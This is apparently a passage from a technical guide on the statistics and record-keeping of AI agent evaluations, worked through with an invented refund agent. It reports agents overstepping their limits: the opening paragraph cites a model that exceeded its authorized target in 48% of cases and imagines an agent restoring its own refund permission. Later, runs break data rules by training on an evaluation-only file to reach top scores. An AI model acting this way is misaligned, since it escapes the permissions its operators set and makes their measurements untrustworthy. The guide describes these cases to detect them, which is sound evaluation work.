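Stronger agents also have more ways around a refusal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. In RetryRealistic, the researchers counted DeepSeek's repair of the file permissions as a correct recovery because they had allowed it. If the refund agent restored its own permission to issue refunds, the payment records would look perfect. Before the test, the shop should write down which repairs it permits. Afterward, it should check the access log as well as the refund.

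## Repeating runs, comparing agents and recording the setup

Even with the state, clock, network, budget and faults under control, the refund agent will pass some trials and fail others. Suppose the shop now has 100 tasks, such as refunds, exchanges and address changes, and its agent passes 60 of them in one run. To judge whether another agent with a 65% pass rate is better, the shop needs to know how much each rate could vary by chance.

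### Differences between tasks and between trials

A score depends on which tasks the tester happened to choose, because some are harder than others. It also depends on luck within each task. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that the two variances add up. If pᵢ is the agent's probability of passing task i, and the shop runs each of n tasks K times, the standard error of the average score is

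SE = √{[Var(pᵢ) + (average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / K] / n}

The true value lies within about two standard errors of the measured score 95% of the time.

Suppose the agent passes each of 50 of the 100 tasks with probability 0.9 and each of the other 50 with probability 0.3. Each probability is 0.3 away from the average of 0.6, so Var(pᵢ) is 0.09. The variance of a single trial is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for an easy task and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for a hard one, or 0.15 on average.

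| Trials per task | Standard error if the tasks are a sample | Standard error if only these tasks matter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 3.9 points |
| 5 | 3.5 points | 1.7 points |
| Unlimited | 3.0 points | 0 |

The middle column applies if the 100 tasks represent the thousands of requests that customers will send next month. More trials can't reduce that error below 3.0 points, because they don't change which tasks are in the test. The right-hand column applies if the shop only wants to know whether an update has made the agent worse on these 100 tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes the same distinction between "data noise" and "prediction noise".

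When new tasks are easy to create, adding them reduces the standard error more than repeating existing ones. With 500 trials, running 500 tasks once each gives a standard error of 2.2 points, compared with 3.5 for running 100 tasks five times each. But the 20 versions of the refund task aren't independent, since an agent that misreads the refund policy may fail them all. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on a reading test where several questions shared a passage. The shop should average the results across each task's versions before calculating the standard error.

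The shop doesn't know the true pᵢ, and the pass rates it observes vary more than the true ones because each includes some luck. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026), a study of methods for improving agents automatically, uses a standard correction that also works here, which is to subtract the trial variance divided by K from the observed variance. If the observed pass rates have a variance of 0.12 with five trials each, the true variance between tasks is about 0.12 − 0.15/5 = 0.09. A negative result means the observed pass rates vary no more than they would by chance, and the tester can treat it as zero.

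### How much agents vary in practice

Most of the variation comes from borderline tasks. *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, reports five runs of one configuration on 32 scenarios. The agent passed 15 scenarios every time and failed one every time, while results on the other 16 changed from run to run. Yet the overall score barely varied, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale.

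Scores vary more between runs on benchmarks with fewer tasks. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) tested one model twice on each of several benchmarks. Most scores differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points between the two runs, but on a benchmark with 50 tasks they differed by about 11 points.

A judge can also account for much of the noise. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images, the success rate over three full runs had a standard deviation of 1.2 points with GPT-5.4 and 0.7 with Kimi 2.6. Judging one fixed set of trials three times gave standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79. Kimi's figure is higher for the judge alone than for the judge and agent together, probably because three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. This is a weakness of the common practice of running a baseline three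 times to find the "noise floor", as *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) does.

The study with the most repeated runs per setup so far covers a single task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts late flights, and scored each result on a million flights the agents never saw. They ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each. In a typical combination, scores had a standard deviation of 0.0107, which is more than the gap of 0.0095 between the best and worst combinations' averages. If a tester had compared two agents on the same model using three runs of each, the weaker agent would have come out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

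To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d when scores have a standard deviation s, each agent needs roughly

runs = 16s² / d²

The largest gap between two agents on the same model was 0.0053, which would take about 66 runs of each to detect. Benchmarks with many tasks need fewer repeats. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a median standard deviation of 1.5 points on SWE-bench Verified. At that level, detecting a two-point difference takes 9 full runs per agent, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36. These counts account only for random variation between runs of the same tasks, so they apply to that benchmark's 500 tasks and not to software repair in general.

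### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

A hard task lowers both agents' scores, so if both attempt the same tasks, much of the difference in difficulty cancels out. The tester calculates the difference dᵢ between the two pass rates on each task, and then

SE of the difference = √(Var(dᵢ) / n)

Suppose agent B is five points better than the shop's agent on every task, with success probabilities of 0.95 and 0.35. With five trials per task, the standard error is about 3.5 points for the shop's agent's score and 3.4 for B's. If the scores are treated as independent, the standard error of their difference is √(3.5² + 3.4²) = 4.9 points, so B's five-point lead could easily be luck. The paired calculation gives a standard error of 2.4 points from the same trials, which makes the lead about twice its standard error.

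The task term disappears completely only because B's advantage is the same on every task. If B were better at refunds but worse at exchanges, the differences would vary from task to task, and repeating runs wouldn't remove that variation. In an example by Miller, where the two agents' task scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing reduces the variance by a third. With the same correlation and 198 tasks, running ten trials per task instead of one lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. The shop should publish the results for each task, because readers can't make a paired comparison from averages alone.

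### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two agents can both complete 80% of trials and still suit different jobs. Testers use two measures to tell them apart. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k trials of a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed, each averaged over the tasks:

pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

pass^k = average of pᵢᵏ

| | Every task has probability 0.8 | Half have 1.0, half have 0.6 |
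|---|---|---|
| Average success | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass@4 | 0.998 | 0.987 |
| pass^4 | 0.41 | 0.56 |

The agent in the right-hand column succeeds every time on half of the tasks, so the shop could let it handle those alone and send the rest to an employee. The other agent fails at the same rate on every task, so the shop would have to check all of its work.

If an agent succeeds in c of m trials of a task, the estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose k successes divided by the number of ways to choose k trials, or C(c, k) / C(m, k). The estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k). If the agent succeeds in four of five trials, only one of the five ways to choose four trials contains no failure, so the task contributes 0.20 to pass^4. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power instead gives 0.8⁴ = 0.41. This shortcut overestimates pass^4 on average because the observed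 rate is noisy, and raising a noisy estimate to a power inflates it.

These measures can differ widely. Bjarnason and colleagues found that, in one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in an average trial, 52.9% at least once in five trials, and 15.5% in all five.

pass@k suits work where someone can compare several attempts before using one, such as a code fix with a reliable test. The shop can't refund a customer four times and keep the best attempt, so pass^k is the better guide to its agent. Even where picking the best attempt is possible, each one needs a check first. Ten of Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's 312 runs broke the task's data rules, for example by training on a file meant only for evaluation, and the seven highest scores were all among them. Once they had rejected such runs, keeping the best of three attempts did reliably improve the result, although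 three runs were far too few to rank the agents.

### Repeated runs on OSWorld

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) repeated OSWorld's desktop tasks to find out why agents succeed at a task once and then fail it. GPT-5, in a harness called Agent S3, completed about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten trials, but only about 36% in all ten. The outcome therefore varied between trials on roughly two tasks in five.

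For the main experiments, the researchers ran every task three times, changed one thing, ran the tasks three times again and compared the results task by task. They used two paired tests. McNemar's test looks only at whether the agent solved a task in all three runs. If b tasks reach that standard after the change and c tasks lose it,

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

With 15 gains and 5 losses, χ² is 5. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 5% of the time. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares the number of successes per task, so it also reflects a change from one success to two on the same task.

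| Model and change | Solved in all three runs, before (%) | After (%) | Net tasks gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B, deterministic output | 22.2 | 16.6 | −20 |
| OpenCUA, deterministic output | 12.5 | 18.0 | +20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, cosmetic changes to the environment | 61.2 | 55.7 | −20 |
| GPT-5, clearer instructions | 45.4 | 57.6 | +48 |
| GPT-5, feedback after each failure | 45.4 | 63.2 | +68 |
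| Kimi 2.5, feedback after each failure | 35.7 | 63.4 | +100 |

All of these changes were statistically significant, but the two tests sometimes disagreed. For example, Kimi succeeded significantly more often per task with clearer instructions, but the net gain of nine in the number of tasks it solved every time could have been luck.

Removing randomness from the output helped one model and hurt another, so randomness can't fully explain why results vary between runs. Unclear instructions mattered more. When the researchers had a model rewrite each instruction to include what the scoring script checks, such as an exact file name, GPT-5 became more consistent, so some of its apparent unreliability was a fault of the test. OSWorld's changes to its instructions could therefore have moved scores by several points.

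The gains from feedback are harder to apply to real use. After the scoring code detected a failure, a simulated user told the agent what was wrong and let it retry, up to five times. A customer who notices a wrong refund a week later can't give the agent such immediate feedback.

### Rerunning, excluding or counting invalid trials

Suppose 50 of the shop's tasks are short and the agent passes 80% of them, while the other 50 are long and it passes 40%. Its true pass rate is 60%. The test machine then crashes during 20 of the long trials.

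| Treatment of the 20 crashed trials | Passes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 52 of 100 | 52% |
| Exclude them | 52 of 80 | 65% |
| Rerun them | 60 of 100 | 60% |

Counting crashes as failures blames the agent for the machine's faults, and excluding them leaves too many easy tasks in the sample. Rerunning gives the right answer here because the crashes were unrelated to how well the agent would have done. If the machine crashed mostly when the agent chose a clumsy, memory-hungry method, reruns would replace bad attempts with better ones and the score would be too high. To prevent this, *InfraBench* (2026), a test of agents that manage computer systems, retries only the failures that occur before the agent starts work. It scores every attempt after that point, so an agent can't get another try by breaking its own environment. This rule counts even a provider's outage halfway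 through against the agent. The shop can rerun such trials if it can confirm the outage from its own logs rather than the agent's account.

Many infrastructure failures are counted against the agent without anyone noticing. The first run in *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) counted 30 trials that had ended in connection errors as failures by the agent. Later, a vision service went offline, and the harness marked the agent wrong for correctly reporting it. *MANGO Arena* (2026), a supply-chain simulation, treated each failed model call as an order for zero goods and logged it as a rule violation. One model's calls had failed because of a limit of 20 requests per minute, and the problem disappeared when the harness kept to that limit. Another model's calls had failed because it used all 12,000 output tokens on hidden reasoning and gave no answer. Those calls should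 count against the agent if the token limit was part of the test, because a customer would also have received nothing.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) describes a shared harness and published logs from 21,730 trials, so outsiders can check the results in detail. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, checked the results for τ-bench's airline tasks. A general-purpose harness had scored 13 points lower than one written for the benchmark. But τ-bench scores a trial only when the conversation formally ends, and the general harness often stopped without formally ending it. Only 51% of its trials had reached the scoring code, compared with 98% for the other harness, and the leaderboard had recorded the rest as failures. When Liu scored the unscored trials, the general harness rose from 30% to 43% and the gap closed.

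Most of that gain came from tasks where the database should stay unchanged, which an agent can pass by doing nothing. On tasks that required a change, the increase was smaller, from 28% to 33%. The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the error and added a warning, but the archived scores are still uncorrected.

This kind of error is hard to spot because few projects publish the number of failed trials. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined 50 popular code repositories for testing and training agents, and none reported failed, errored or skipped runs next to the score. How missing fixes are counted can change the gap between two agents, even if they use the same model. On SWE-bench Verified, one GPT-4o agent submitted no fix for 50 of the 500 tasks and another for only 4. The gap between their scores was 15.6 points if missing fixes counted as failures and 13.3 if those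 tasks were left out.

*Async-RBench* (2026), which tests agents on tasks that run in the background, has a good set of rules to adopt in advance. Reruns keep the same task, model and settings, and each planned trial contributes exactly one valid score, never the best of several. *Accelerate Bench* had 65 more valid runs than it needed and avoided choosing among them by always using the three most recent. In paired comparisons, *ETA* (2026), a study of robot agents, invalidates both agents' matching trials if a fault may have affected either one.

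Finally, the tester should report coverage, the number of scored trials divided by the number planned. In its follow-up experiments, *From Evidence to Action* (2026) scored 2,062 of 2,073 planned trials, or 99.47%. The 11 missing trials could change the average score by at most about half a percentage point.

### Spreading out and alternating the runs

Suppose the model's servers are slow every afternoon, so more trials time out and any agent's pass rate drops by ten points. If the shop tests agent A in the mornings and agent B in the afternoons, two equally good agents will appear to differ by ten points. Adding trials on the same timetable will make this false difference look more certain.

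The shop should instead run both agents on one task at nearly the same time, choosing at random which goes first, before moving to the next task. It should also spread each task's trials over several days, because the agents may use different providers and one provider may perform poorly on a given day. Buchanan and colleagues note that Anthropic ran 5 to 15 trials per task in staggered batches for Claude Opus 4.6's score on Terminal-Bench. The shop should balance the agents across machines too. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had every machine run every combination of agent and model, so that a slow machine couldn't hurt just one combination.

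Trials run on the same day share that day's conditions, so the shop should look at the daily differences as well as the total. If B leads by 6, 4, 5, 7 and 3 points on five days, its average lead of five points is believable. If it leads by 25, −5, 0, 10 and −5, the average is the same, but one unusual day produced it.

Sometimes alternating isn't possible. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran a larger model the day after a smaller one and found it better by 0.0091. They then checked that the larger model's scores hadn't drifted between the first and second half of its runs, and that a smaller experiment with both models on the same day had given a similar gain. These checks make it unlikely that a change in the servers caused the difference, but they can't rule it out.

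### The record that another team needs

Masters and colleagues propose that researchers publish the full record of every trial, the rule used to calculate a score from them, and a list of whatever the calculation left out. Another team can then apply a different rule without running new trials.

The record also has to show who performed each action. τ-bench's scoring code carries out the correct solution in the same environment the agent used, and the leaderboard saved those steps as the agent's own. Liu found these misattributed steps in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the agent had made no tool calls, yet the log contained a complete correct solution.

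The record of each trial should also include the version of the scoring code, because rescoring old trials with newer code is a new measurement. In τ²-bench, a rescoring command didn't recognize the type of four saved files and rebuilt their environment without the customer's tools. The scores fell by 59 to 82 points, and the command reported no error. Buchanan and colleagues recommend numbered releases with a fingerprint for each task. Anyone who rescores old trials should also list every verdict that changed.

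Here is the record for an invented test of the refund agent, with and without one fault.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Refund task, 20 versions, release 1.2, one fingerprint per version |
| Environment | Orders software 5.3, mail server 2.1, payment replica 1.4, with a fingerprint of each image and starting state |
| Reset | All three services together, from stored copies, before every trial |
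| Clock | Starts at 10:00 a.m. on March 20 on every machine and runs at normal speed |
| Harness and scoring code | Release 2.0, including prompts and tool descriptions, with fingerprints |
| Model | Dated version name, temperature 1.0; the provider's internal build is unknown |
| Customer | A fixed email, no user simulator |
| Memory | 2 GB guaranteed; the container software kills the trial at 6 GB |
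| Time | 10 minutes from the first model call, including model time; the harness checks between calls and stops any command after 60 seconds |
| Money | $1 in model fees at the prices of December 1; the payment replica allows one refund, up to the order's amount |
| Network | The three services only; model calls go through the harness; the provider's web search is off |
| Faults | None in 200 trials; in the other 200, the first valid refund call times out after the payment has gone through |
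| Schedule | Five days, with two clean trials and two faulted trials of each version per day, in random order |
| Trials | 409 started; 6 model outages and 3 machine crashes, all rerun; 400 scored |
| Results | 160 of 200 without the fault (80%, standard error 4 points); 120 of 200 with it (60%, standard error 5 points) |

The shop should publish the files for all 409 trials with this table. Each file should include the conversation, the tool calls, the state before and after, any injected fault, the time spent in the model and in tools, and the verdict. For the nine invalid trials, the shop should also give the reason and link to the rerun. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) similarly records each rerun beside the original. The shop should remove passwords and login tokens and say that it has done so. If someone later finds an error, the shop should put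 the correction in the archive itself, since people who have already copied a score may never see a notice on a website.

### Checks for a reviewer

A reviewer with this record can test most of it in a day.

1. *Rebuild the environment.* Install the listed versions, reset twice and compare the fingerprints with the published ones.

2. *Run the known answers.* Do one null run and one reference run on each of the 20 versions. Every null run must fail and every reference run must pass, with and without the fault. Terminal-Bench's maintainers can start a reference run automatically when someone proposes a change to a task. This also catches tasks that have stopped working because an outside package or website changed, which was a problem in 12 of the 28 tasks that Buchanan and colleagues repaired.

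3. *Count the trials.* The 409 files should consist of 400 scored trials and 9 invalid ones, each with a reason that the rules allow. The scoring code must have run on all 400. If the test compares several agents, their shares of invalid trials should be similar.

4. *Score the saved trials again.* The same version of the scoring code should give the same verdicts. When Liu did this with the airline records that had originally reached the scoring code, all 1,951 results matched.

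5. *Compare the agent with itself.* *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test, a comparison of two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise. The reviewer can compare the first five clean trials of each version with the last five. With 100 trials on each side, a gap of more than about 11 points suggests that something changed during the week.

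6. *Change the exclusion rule.* Recalculate the score with the invalid trials counted as failures. Here, that lowers the overall pass rate from 280 of 400 (70%) to 280 of 409 (68%), so the choice hardly matters. If it changed the order of two agents, the report should give both versions.

7. *Repeat a sample.* Run two new clean trials of each version, 40 in all. The difference from the published 80% has a standard error of about seven points, so 30 passes (75%) would agree with the shop's result. With 26 passes (65%), the reviewer should compare the two setups line by line, starting with the model, in case of a silent update.
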